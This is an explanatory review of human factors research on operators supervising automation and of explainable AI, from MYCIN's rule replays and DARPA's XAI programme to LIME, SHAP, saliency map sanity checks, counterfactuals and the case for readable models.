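# Explainable AI and human factors research on automation in safety-critical work

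## What human factors research knows about people supervising automation

Automation is a machine or program that does part of a task a person would otherwise do. The term covers both systems with hand-written rules, such as an autopilot holding an aircraft at 30,000 feet, and systems that learn from data, such as a neural network that marks suspicious areas on a chest X-ray. The operator is the trained person who uses or supervises the system during work, such as a pilot, air traffic controller, clinician or ship's navigator. Human factors is the study of how people perform within work systems and the design of those systems to fit them. Automation psychology is the branch of human factors concerned with people and automation. Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of methods from computer science for making an AI system's outputs or inner workings understandable to people.

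Explainable AI (XAI) and human factors research are both relevant whenever an operator has to judge whether an AI system is right. XAI methods produce information about the system, and human factors research provides evidence about what people do with such information at work.

Much of this evidence is older than today's AI. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) recounts how research on people and automation developed around safety-critical systems. This research judges a system by the operator's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. All four appear in a five-page paper from 1983, though not always under those names.

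### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where computers had taken over much of the routine control, with some examples from the flight deck. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers may see operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove them from the system. But designers still leave operators the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. In practice, operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

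Operators who take over from automation need manual control skills that they don't practice while monitoring. Bainbridge cited studies of process operators who had to bring a plant to a new output level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its target, while inexperienced operators overcorrected and the output swung back and forth around it. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. After taking over, such operators cannot easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or they have misjudged their own adjustments. They usually take over after something has already gone wrong, when the job requires more skill and a lighter workload than average, and they have neither.

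Knowledge of a process also fades without use, because people recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noticed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing. Someone who must intervene within seconds has no time to do this. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

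Monitoring an automated system is in some ways harder than it looks. Laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Having the operator keep a written log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, because it was installed to decide faster than he can and to take more into account. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if the operator must follow the decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and criteria he can understand, at a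 speed he can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

Training is the obvious remedy, though the most reliable systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on it. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Written procedures cannot cover every case, so employers train operators to follow them but also rely on operators to improvise. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies this point to human factors engineering itself. The discipline tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability and to control it through training, procedures, design and automation, but few of those measures would work if people could not vary what they do.

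Bainbridge's paper argues from small studies and observations of practice, and reports no new experiment. Later evidence has mostly supported her argument. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites reports of lost manual skill in aviation and vehicle automation, and a count of 26 accidents at major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. These accidents show that experienced professional crews had this difficulty, though the count doesn't measure how many accidents the same automation prevented.

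### Situation awareness outside the control loop

People supervising automation can lose situation awareness, and the field's standard account of it comes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. Her 1988 definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. For example, a pilot cruising on autopilot sees that the left fuel tank reads well below the right one (perception). She recognises that the cause is a leak rather than uneven consumption (comprehension). She then works out that the aircraft will reach its destination without enough reserve fuel (projection), and she starts looking for a nearer airport.

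Each level depends on the one before, and automation can disrupt the first. If a system moved fuel between the two tanks to keep them balanced, without alerting anyone, the imbalance would never appear on the gauges. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for it, so that the trend goes unnoticed until it is beyond control.

Situation awareness concerns the present moment, while a mental model is a person's lasting understanding of how a system works and where it fails. In the fuel example, the pilot's mental model would include knowing that the balancing system exists and when it acts. She uses this model to decide where to look and how to interpret what she finds, so a poor one produces poor situation awareness even when every gauge is in plain view.

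Researchers call a supervisor who has lost track of the process "out of the loop". Endsley attributes this to poor information displays, lapses of vigilance and the loss of mental engagement that comes from no longer doing the task. Her "automation conundrum" holds that adding automation and making it more reliable leaves its overseers less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over. People are not reliably aware of this. Across 37 studies that she pooled, people's beliefs about their own situation awareness matched objective measures very poorly. In a study of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% thought the car's autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent. Both answers could be honest, because a driver who no longer has to steer can look around more and still miss a critical event.

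Automation does not always reduce workload, the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person can give. According to Endsley, it often lowers manual effort much of the time but raises mental effort at critical moments. Bainbridge cited an experiment in which people controlled a single variable better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the full complexity of a cockpit simulator. In another study she reported, a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the literature on cars that steer and brake themselves under a driver's supervision as mixed, with some studies finding poor levels of workload and others finding levels much like those of manual driving.

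### Which part of the task the machine takes

Designers need to decide which functions to automate and how far, because "more automation" is too vague to guide a design. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for these decisions. It divides a task into four stages, based on a simple model of how people process information: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. For example, when two aircraft are on converging courses, equipment on board one detects the other's position (gathering), software works out that their paths will cross (analysing), the system recommends a climb (deciding), and the autopilot flies it (acting). A designer could automate the task up to any of these stages.

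Within a stage, the machine can also do more or less of the work. Hornbæk and his co-authors reproduce a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person gets no help, at level 4 the computer suggests one action, at level 6 it gives the person a fixed time to veto before it acts, and at level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the person. Alarms show how stage and level combine. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* ranks a general alarm below one that names the specific problem, and ranks both below a system that also advises on the response.

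A failure is harder to catch when the machine decides or acts than when it only gathers and analyses information. If the machine stops at analysis, the operator still has to look at the evidence to choose an action, so she may notice a wrong reading. Once the machine recommends the action, she can do her job without examining the evidence. Hornbæk and colleagues add that people notice changes less when another agent controls them, and that a decision carries assumptions about costs and values which an analysis need not. An operator may agree with every fact the system used and still not know how it weighed a delay against a risk. When the machine also carries out the action, its error is already under way by the time she begins to check.

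In a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, routine performance improved as the degree of automation rose, but performance after the automation broke down got worse. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action.

Most of those experiments tested students, though, and trained crews may behave differently. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators on realistic procedures in a full-scale plant simulator. Situation awareness improved with more automation, and the predicted effects on workload and on performance after failures did not appear. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test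 of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested for the trade-off. The trade-off is reasonably well supported for simple laboratory tasks, but how large it is for expert crews with good displays is still unknown.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Misuse is relying on automation when it isn't warranted, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley popularized these terms in 1997. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. That may have been disuse, or the operators may have had no other way to practice manual control. Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore a system, sometimes rightly. The usual advice for avoiding both misuse and disuse is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what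 the system can do.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, which can lead people to repeat the system's errors. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguished two forms. In an error of omission, the operator fails to respond to a problem because the system gave no warning. For example, a crew carries on despite smoke coming from an engine because the fire alarm is silent. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice. For example, a crew shuts down a healthy engine because a display wrongly shows it as faulty.

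In such cases, the information that would have exposed the mistake is often available. According to Endsley, people miss it partly because they start from the machine's recommendation and look for evidence that bears on it, rather than forming their own judgement separately and then comparing the two. This encourages them to find support for the recommendation, so a second opinion from someone who has already seen it is worth less than it seems.

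An operator who accepts a single error from an automated system has not necessarily been careless. Checking takes time, and if the system is nearly always right, it may be sensible to check it only occasionally. Calling this misuse requires knowing how often the system fails, how serious the consequences are, and what else needed the operator's attention.

### Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds, so the same input can have different effects. Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode the operator has in mind and the one the system is in. For example, a dial might set the angle of descent in one mode and the rate of descent in another, with the same digits standing for either 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet a minute. At 150 knots, an aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees loses a little under 900 feet a minute. If the pilot means 3.3 degrees but the dial is set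 to rate of descent, the aircraft drops nearly four times as fast.

Airline pilots describe their trouble with automation in three questions: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? The aviation literature usually credits Earl Wiener, who studied crews on the computerised flight decks of the 1980s, with recording these questions. They resemble Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, applied to the machine instead of the world outside.

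Pilots were asking these questions before machine learning was used in cockpits. The flight computers followed rules that engineers had written and could read, so an answer to "why" existed somewhere in the manufacturer's documents, but the crew did not have it when they needed it. Endsley cites a 1999 review that found that inadequate understanding of the automation and the poor visibility of its behaviour were among the biggest factors in automation accidents and incidents. The field's answer to the pilots' questions is display transparency, which means giving real-time information on what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

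### What learning systems make worse

Endsley argues that replacing hand-written rules with machine learning does not remove these problems, because they come from the change in the person's role. People still lose skills, find monitoring dull, and face a heavier workload at the wrong moment. She also identifies several difficulties that machine learning makes worse.

Machine learning harms operators' mental models most. An operator could in principle learn the rules of conventional automation, but a learned model has no distinct rules to read, and often even its developers do not know which features of a situation it uses. Users therefore build their mental models from experience and often get them wrong. Research that Endsley cites from an explainable AI programme found that these mistaken mental models are hard to correct. The system may also change as it learns from new data, so a mental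 model that was accurate last year may be wrong this year, without any sign of the change. If engineers freeze the learned model before release, operators face this second problem only at each update.

Hidden bias also makes automation hard to supervise. A system performs worse in conditions that are poorly represented in its training data, and managers commonly count on the operator to compensate. But the operator and the developers may not know which conditions these are. When the system makes a wrong recommendation in one of them, the operator's own reasoning starts from that recommendation, which adds the system's bias to her own.

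People judge how far to rely on information by its source, its age and whether other evidence conflicts with it. A chatbot's fluent, confident writing can also hide these cues. Endsley supports the point with a test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 known misinformation topics. The test used an early 2023 version, so the figure is no guide to current models, but the argument about missing cues does not depend on it.

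Endsley's case here rests mostly on inference from older research, with few experiments on operators supervising learning systems. Her first irony, that AI is "still not that intelligent", has become dated faster than the rest. Better models would not resolve the conundrum, however. If it holds, a system that fails less often leaves its supervisor less prepared when it does fail. Endsley wants AI systems to explain their capabilities and limits so that operators can form accurate mental models. But she finds that existing methods have often served developers better than end users, and that people making decisions in real time may have no time to study an explanation.

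## How explainable AI began within computer science

Computer scientists were building programs that could explain their own conclusions a decade before Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*. These programs, called expert systems, applied rules that programmers had written with specialists. Their explanations served developers better than end users, a weakness Endsley also finds in current methods. One of the first expert systems was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began developing in 1972 to help doctors identify the bacteria behind severe infections and choose antibiotics.

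### MYCIN's replayed rules

Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce one of MYCIN's rules in English in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Under this rule, if an organism is Gram-negative (it loses a violet dye in a standard laboratory test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria, a genus that includes one cause of meningitis. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

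MYCIN worked backwards through such rules. It started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and looked for rules that could achieve it. Each condition in those rules then became a new goal, which MYCIN resolved by using further rules or asking the doctor. The program could therefore look up the reason for every question it asked.

MYCIN's fifteenth question in one consultation was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor typed WHY instead of answering, MYCIN displayed its current goal, finding the organism's category, and the rule it was trying to apply. Three of the rule's conditions already held: the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, the rule would give a certainty of 0.8 that the organism was one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes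 many gut bacteria. Typing WHY again displayed the next goal, finding the organism's identity, and the rule for inferring that identity from the category.

The HOW command worked in the other direction, showing how MYCIN had established a condition. When the doctor typed HOW and the number of the oxygen condition, MYCIN displayed the conclusions of an earlier rule. For the Gram stain, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question where the doctor had entered the result.

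To produce these answers, MYCIN kept a "history tree" that recorded its goals, the rules it had tried for each goal, and whether those rules had succeeded. It answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. It worded its answers using English templates for the 60 building blocks that made up every rule, so a new rule needed no new text. The doctor could also ask why MYCIN had not reached some other conclusion, and the program would look for what had stopped the relevant rules.

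MYCIN's explanations were highly faithful, meaning that they reflected what the program actually computed. The rule shown on the screen was the rule the program was using. Explanations of when it tried each rule were an exception. MYCIN could not read the code that made that decision, so the programmers wrote their own knowledge of the code into the explanation routines.

The facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At its weekly meetings, the group realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. Randall Davis later replaced RULE with WHY and added HOW. When the project surveyed 200 physicians several years later, they rated good explanations as the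 most important requirement for a consultation program.

But few doctors could use MYCIN's explanations. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, describe the obstacles of the late 1970s. There were no patient databases, so someone had to type in all the data by hand. Clinics and wards had no terminals, and a consultation took 20 minutes. The program's developers, who already knew how it worked, used the explanations most. Clancey (2019) recalled that he and his colleagues relied on them every day to refine their models of disease and diagnosis.

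### What a replay left out

Under another MYCIN rule, if a patient has an infection and lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. A doctor who asked for the reasoning would see this rule but not the reason for it, which is that a fungus in the valley's soil infects people who breathe it in. The developers did not at first consider this a defect. They expected doctors to know such associations already, and to follow the advice once experts had tested and approved it. The missing reasons became a problem when the developers tried to extend the rules or teach students with them. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey argued that such rules condense underlying models of disease and can be justified only by those models.

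The San Joaquin rule also contains a strategy that the display did not show. Its conditions are ordered so that MYCIN establishes that there is an infection before it considers whether the infection is fungal. Other rules existed only to make the program work, and could mean little to a doctor.

MYCIN also took no account of earlier exchanges, so users had to specify each question in full. Its developers found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. In 1988 Johanna Moore and William Swartout named the underlying mistake the "recap as explanation myth". A recap could be accurate and still be incomprehensible, or answer a question the user had not asked.

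Swartout had been working on the problem since the 1970s, with programs that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, such a program requests the patient's calcium level and the doctor asks why. The reply is that the goal is to begin therapy, that one step is to check sensitivities, and that the program is now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This shows where the question fits in the program's plan but doesn't give the medical reason for it, which is that high calcium makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis, so the patient may need a lower dose. Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) was one of the first systems to separate such justifications from accounts of the program's steps, and to draw on background knowledge to provide them. Its successor, the Explainable Expert System, generated both its advice and its explanations from a single specification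 of that knowledge.

Even such a system cannot give a deeper justification for some rules, because nobody fully understands why some treatments work. Justifications can also mislead. Mueller and colleagues imagine a system that tells its users that the country's best physicians contributed to it. This might persuade a doctor to accept the advice, but it would not help her recognise bad advice. Wick and Thompson's REX system (1992) reconstructed a separate argument for each conclusion. This argument was easier to follow than the program's own reasoning, but it did not show the user how the program reached its answer.

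### User models and contrastive questions

MYCIN gave a medical student and a specialist the same answer. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) argued that a program should tailor its explanations to the user, and built a prototype that did so. They rated rules and concepts for complexity, and concepts also for importance. The program used these ratings, along with the user's expertise and preferred level of detail, to choose which links in a causal chain to show. The expertise and detail settings formed a simple user model, which is a program's representation of what the person knows or needs.

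GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules, had a more ambitious user model. When a student asked for patient data or proposed a diagnosis, GUIDON worked backwards through the rules to infer which ones the student was overlooking. Tutoring programs also produced the most impressive results of the period. After about 25 hours with SHERLOCK, which taught fault-finding in electronic circuits, apprentices with three years' experience outperformed practitioners with ten or more. The researcher who ran the test credited realistic scenarios and learning by doing, so the result is weak evidence that the explanations themselves helped. The apprentices were also studying, with time to think, rather than supervising a process.

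Researchers also paid more attention to contrastive questions, which ask why one thing happened instead of another. A doctor who asks "why E. coli?" may want to know what rules out Pseudomonas, in which case a list of the evidence for E. coli might not help. MYCIN could answer some of these questions, and researchers working on the second generation of systems developed the idea. Marek Druzdzel and Max Henrion's system, for example, presented the likelihood of the best option alongside scenarios for less likely ones. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, later argued that every why-question is contrastive, even when the person asking doesn't state the alternative.

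By the end of the 1980s, researchers had fairly demanding standards for explanations. Moore and Swartout wanted systems that could take follow-up questions and try a different approach when the first answer failed. Most of the systems remained research prototypes, so few researchers tested these ideas with working operators.

### The explainability winter

Expert systems fell out of favour in the early 1990s, and so did most research on explanation. Mueller and colleagues call the next two decades an "explainability winter" and illustrate it with a yearly count of the relevant publications they found, which depends on what they searched for. They also found that some work continued under other names, in tutoring, probabilistic reasoning and simulations with software agents, and often reached conclusions similar to those of the 1980s.

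Mueller and colleagues remark that cognitive systems engineering, which designs a person and a computer together as one work system, had no equivalent of an AI winter while second-generation systems were in development. Researchers in this field often put the missing knowledge into the interface instead of having the program explain itself. In a 1995 experiment by de Greef and Neerincx, people with little expertise did better with a statistics program when its interface followed a model of how an expert reasons. Human factors research on automation was also active in these years, producing the four-stage model of automation and Parasuraman and Riley's work on misuse and disuse. Computer scientists who returned to explanation in the 2010s could therefore draw on two decades of research on operators, most of it from outside their field.

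### Deep learning revives the subject

The revival came from the success of machine learning, especially deep neural networks after a 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. Such a network might turn a photograph of a mole into a cancer score using millions of numbers learned from examples. No specialist wrote those numbers, and none of them stands for a term like "Gram-negative", so a program could replay the steps of the computation but not express them in such terms.

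Mueller and colleagues attribute the new interest to two problems. Users could not tell how the systems reached their decisions, so they could not defend those decisions to others. Developers often did not understand their own systems either. Many of the new papers addressed the developers' problem with methods that helped researchers see what a network had learned.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, planned its explainable AI programme in 2015, called for proposals in August 2016, and funded the research from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to help end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended users included intelligence analysts who need to know why an algorithm has flagged some activity, and operators deciding how to use an autonomous system on its next mission.

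David Gunning, who created the programme, expressed the user's needs as questions in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The first is close to a question Wiener recorded from airline pilots, and the second is the contrastive question of the 1980s. The pilots' other two questions, about present and future behaviour, matter more to someone supervising a system as it runs than to an analyst reviewing its output.

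Eleven teams developed explainable models and interfaces, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the US Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation. Developers could alter a deep network to produce explanations along with its outputs, build a model that people could interpret from the start, or fit a simpler model to the behaviour of an opaque one, as the LIME method does. DARPA assumed that the most accurate models were usually the hardest to explain, and wanted to offer future designers a range of compromises between accuracy and explainability.

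The psychology team was there because researchers can have a technique for generating explanations without knowing which explanations work for people. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, list the psychological requirements for effective explanation as a separate research problem, alongside models and interfaces. One open question, according to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016), was whether a machine should describe its actions through analogies or examples. The review by Mueller and colleagues came from this team. They found many tested hypotheses in psychology but no comprehensive theory that made strong predictions, and most of the experiments had used college students or schoolchildren.

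DARPA had also asked the psychology team for a computational model of explanation. In their retrospective, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) concede that this was "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models, which helped the other teams design user studies. The organisers also dropped their plan to test every system on common problems, in favour of a wider variety of tasks. This broadened the programme but made the teams' results harder to compare.

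About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Gunning and colleagues report that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough. Explanations were particularly useful when the AI was wrong. Training a system to produce explanations sometimes improved the system's own performance, which was some evidence against the organisers' starting assumption about accuracy. The organisers concluded that no single method suits every user, that the effectiveness of explanations was still hard to measure, and that the field needed to draw more on human factors and psychology.

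These assessments come from the programme's own managers and evaluator. About 10,800 of the participants worked through the studies unsupervised, many of them on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. This is a large sample of people using AI advice on experimental tasks, but it offers little direct evidence about trained operators whose mistakes have consequences.

In February 2019, about halfway through the programme, Mueller and colleagues warned in a review that the new systems might repeat the faults of the first generation, and predicted that researchers would have to relearn many of the lessons of the 1980s. MYCIN's developers had started from rules that experts could put into words. Mueller and colleagues thought that without such rules, the new systems might struggle to match even the explanations that researchers had judged inadequate in the early 1980s. They also found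 that designers were again generally ignoring what users knew and wanted. Many explanations, such as heat maps of the pixels behind a classification, justified a single output without helping the user to build a mental model of the system. Clancey, a co-author of the review, argued later that year that designers should treat explanation as part of the whole work system.

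## How current methods produce an explanation, and what they leave out

Unlike MYCIN, a neural network has no written rules to display, so most current methods are post hoc, meaning that they calculate an explanation of a finished model's outputs. Many give local explanations, which concern a single output, such as why a model rated one patient at high risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). A global explanation summarises how the model behaves across all patients, for instance that it generally relies more on blood pressure than on age. A nurse at the bedside needs a local explanation, because a measurement that hardly matters on average may determine her patient's rating. A global explanation would be more informative for a hospital choosing between two models.

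### Feature attribution with LIME and SHAP

Feature attribution gives each input feature, such as a heart rate or a word, a number for its contribution to the output. One popular method, LIME, needs only the case and a way to run the model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes how LIME makes many altered copies of the case, each with some features removed, and runs the model on each. LIME then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation. It removes features from text by deleting words, and from a photograph by dividing the picture into patches and filling each removed patch with the average of its neighbours.

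The weighted sum is a straight-line approximation, so it can mislead where the model's behaviour changes sharply near the case. It also depends on what counts as close to the original case. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's designers chose such settings by rule of thumb, so its weights may not add up to the model's actual output.

Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP, uses Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. In SHAP the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The value for feature $i$ is

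$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is the change in expected output when $i$ is added to the group. The fraction weights the groups so that the result is an average over every order in which the features could be added.

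Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 10% with no information, 20% with only heart rate, 30% with only lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) and 60% with both. Adding heart rate first raises the estimate from 10% to 20%, or 10 points. Adding it after lactate raises the estimate from 30% to 60%, or 30 points. The average for heart rate is therefore 20 points. Lactate adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, for an average of 30. The two averages add up to the full 50-point rise from 10% to 60%.

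Lundberg and Lee call this adding-up property local accuracy. They show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have it and meet two other conditions. The first is that a feature absent from the input gets a value of zero. The second is that a feature's value does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives the proof more formally.

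This uniqueness holds only after someone has decided how to treat missing features. Most models cannot accept a blank, so SHAP averages the model's output over values the missing feature might have had. If the missing feature is heart rate and the patient has high lactate, those values should come from other patients with high lactate. A common shortcut treats the features as independent and draws heart rates from all patients, so the model runs on combinations that rarely occur in real patients. Two programs can therefore give different SHAP values for the same prediction. Exact calculation is also impractical with many features, since 30 features form over a billion groups, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample.

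The sepsis values also do not show how heart rate and lactate interact. Heart rate alone adds 10 points and lactate alone adds 20, but the two together add 50. The Shapley formula splits the extra 20 points equally between them, so a nurse who sees 20 points for heart rate and 30 for lactate cannot tell that 20 of the 50 points come from the combination.

Even with a perfect account of the arithmetic, she would not know whether the model is right about this patient, because SHAP values add up to the model's output whether that output is right or wrong. She also would not know whether the patient resembles the people in the training data. If the model had learned only from adults, SHAP would divide up a newborn's risk score in the same way. She would still have to decide whether to repeat the lactate test, call a doctor or wait, because the values divide up a risk and do not compare these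 options.

### Saliency maps and randomisation tests

A saliency map applies the same idea to images. It is a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to the model's score for a given class, such as "bird". The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much that score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the picture fades in from a blank baseline. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at a late layer of the network and marks broad regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network.

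A heat map shows where the important pixels are but not how the model used them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a method produced almost identical maps to explain why a picture of a dog might be a husky and why it might be a flute.

A map can also look convincing when it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as more layers are randomized. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, barely did. These looked much like the output of an edge detector,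 a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, although its pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Someone judging the map by eye could easily miss the change.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its predictions on new images were no better than chance. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that many methods still produced sensible-looking maps for this network, such as one that traced the shape of a handwritten zero.

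*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* disputes how much these tests prove, arguing that the choice of tasks confounded the result. For example, if a picture contains little besides a handwritten zero, maps for two very different models may both highlight the zero without either being wrong. On tasks designed to avoid this problem, guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. The objection weakens the case against particular methods, but it doesn't justify judging a map by whether it looks right.

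### Methods that disagree

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had seen methods give conflicting explanations. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

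The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four data sets. For a model that sorted news sentences by topic, they took the 11 words that each method ranked highest. In most comparisons between two methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank. LIME and SHAP agreed much more on photographs, where they ranked large patches and their rankings had a correlation of about 0.9. Integrated Gradients and another gradient method ranked single pixels, and the correlation between their rankings was close to zero. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

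Two methods can disagree even when both are faithful to the model. Suppose a model adds half a point of risk for every year of age, the average patient is 60 and this patient is 40. The gradient for age is positive, because the risk would rise if the patient were older. The SHAP value is minus 10 points, because the patient is 20 years younger than average. An operator who sees only "age" with a plus or minus sign cannot tell which of these two measures is being shown.

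Some tests compare an explanation with the model rather than with other explanations. One such test removes the features a method ranks highest, retrains the model without them and measures how far its accuracy falls. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites a study in which gradient-based rankings did no better than random ones on this test. It also cites work in which LIME and SHAP tended to give the top rank to a word that had contributed nothing. Researchers could recognise that error only because they already knew what the model used, and Krishna and colleagues note that this is typically unknown in practice.

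### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual methods search for the smallest change to a case that would make the model give the output the user wants instead. For a sepsis alarm, the result might be that the alarm would have stayed silent if the patient's lactate had been 2.1 instead of 3.8. Such explanations suit the contrastive questions that researchers on expert systems studied in the 1980s.

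There is usually more than one such change. A lower heart rate might also have silenced the alarm, and the nurse sees whichever change the program counts as smaller. Someone therefore has to decide how many heartbeats per minute count as equal to one unit of lactate. Without further limits, the search may also propose a combination of measurements that no patient could have, or an impossible change, such as making the patient 20 years younger.

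A counterfactual can also look like advice. If a lower heart rate would have silenced the alarm, a drug that slows the heart would also lower the score. But the drug would not treat the infection, and the next nurse would have no alarm to warn her.

### The case for readable models

Some models need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. A short decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and a scoring sheet adds points for each risk factor. Either one is a global explanation of the model, and it also becomes a local explanation when a nurse works through it with a patient's values.

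In 2019 Rudin argued that designers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Post hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong about the model, because an explanation that always matched it would amount to the model itself. The user cannot tell when this happens, so she has reason to doubt both the prediction and the explanation. Afroogh and colleagues describe a criminal justice case in which a poor explanation suggested that a model depended on a person's race. The model more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data. Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate. She argued that when the data consist of meaningful measurements, a carefully built readable model often does as well as an opaque one.

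The usual argument for complex models is that they are often more accurate, as Lundberg and Lee maintain, along with Krishna and colleagues. This is most persuasive for images and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. If an opaque model finds cases of sepsis that a scoring sheet misses, choosing the sheet because it is easier to read harms patients. A hospital can find out whether the model does find more cases by testing both on its own records.

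People may not notice a model's mistakes even when they can read the model. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which a supposedly interpretable model made people less able to detect and correct its errors. A readable rule can also leave out the reasons behind it, as MYCIN's San Joaquin Valley rule did.

Rudin's argument is strongest where the model uses a modest number of measurements and the buyer can specify its design. Many organisations instead buy a proprietary model whose inner workings they cannot see, so a post hoc explanation may be the only one available to them.

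### Written reasons from language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes natural language explanations, which are free-text reasons for an answer, from a chain of thought, which is the steps a model writes out before it answers. An operator can read either without training in statistics and can ask follow-up questions, as Moore and Swartout wanted in the 1980s.

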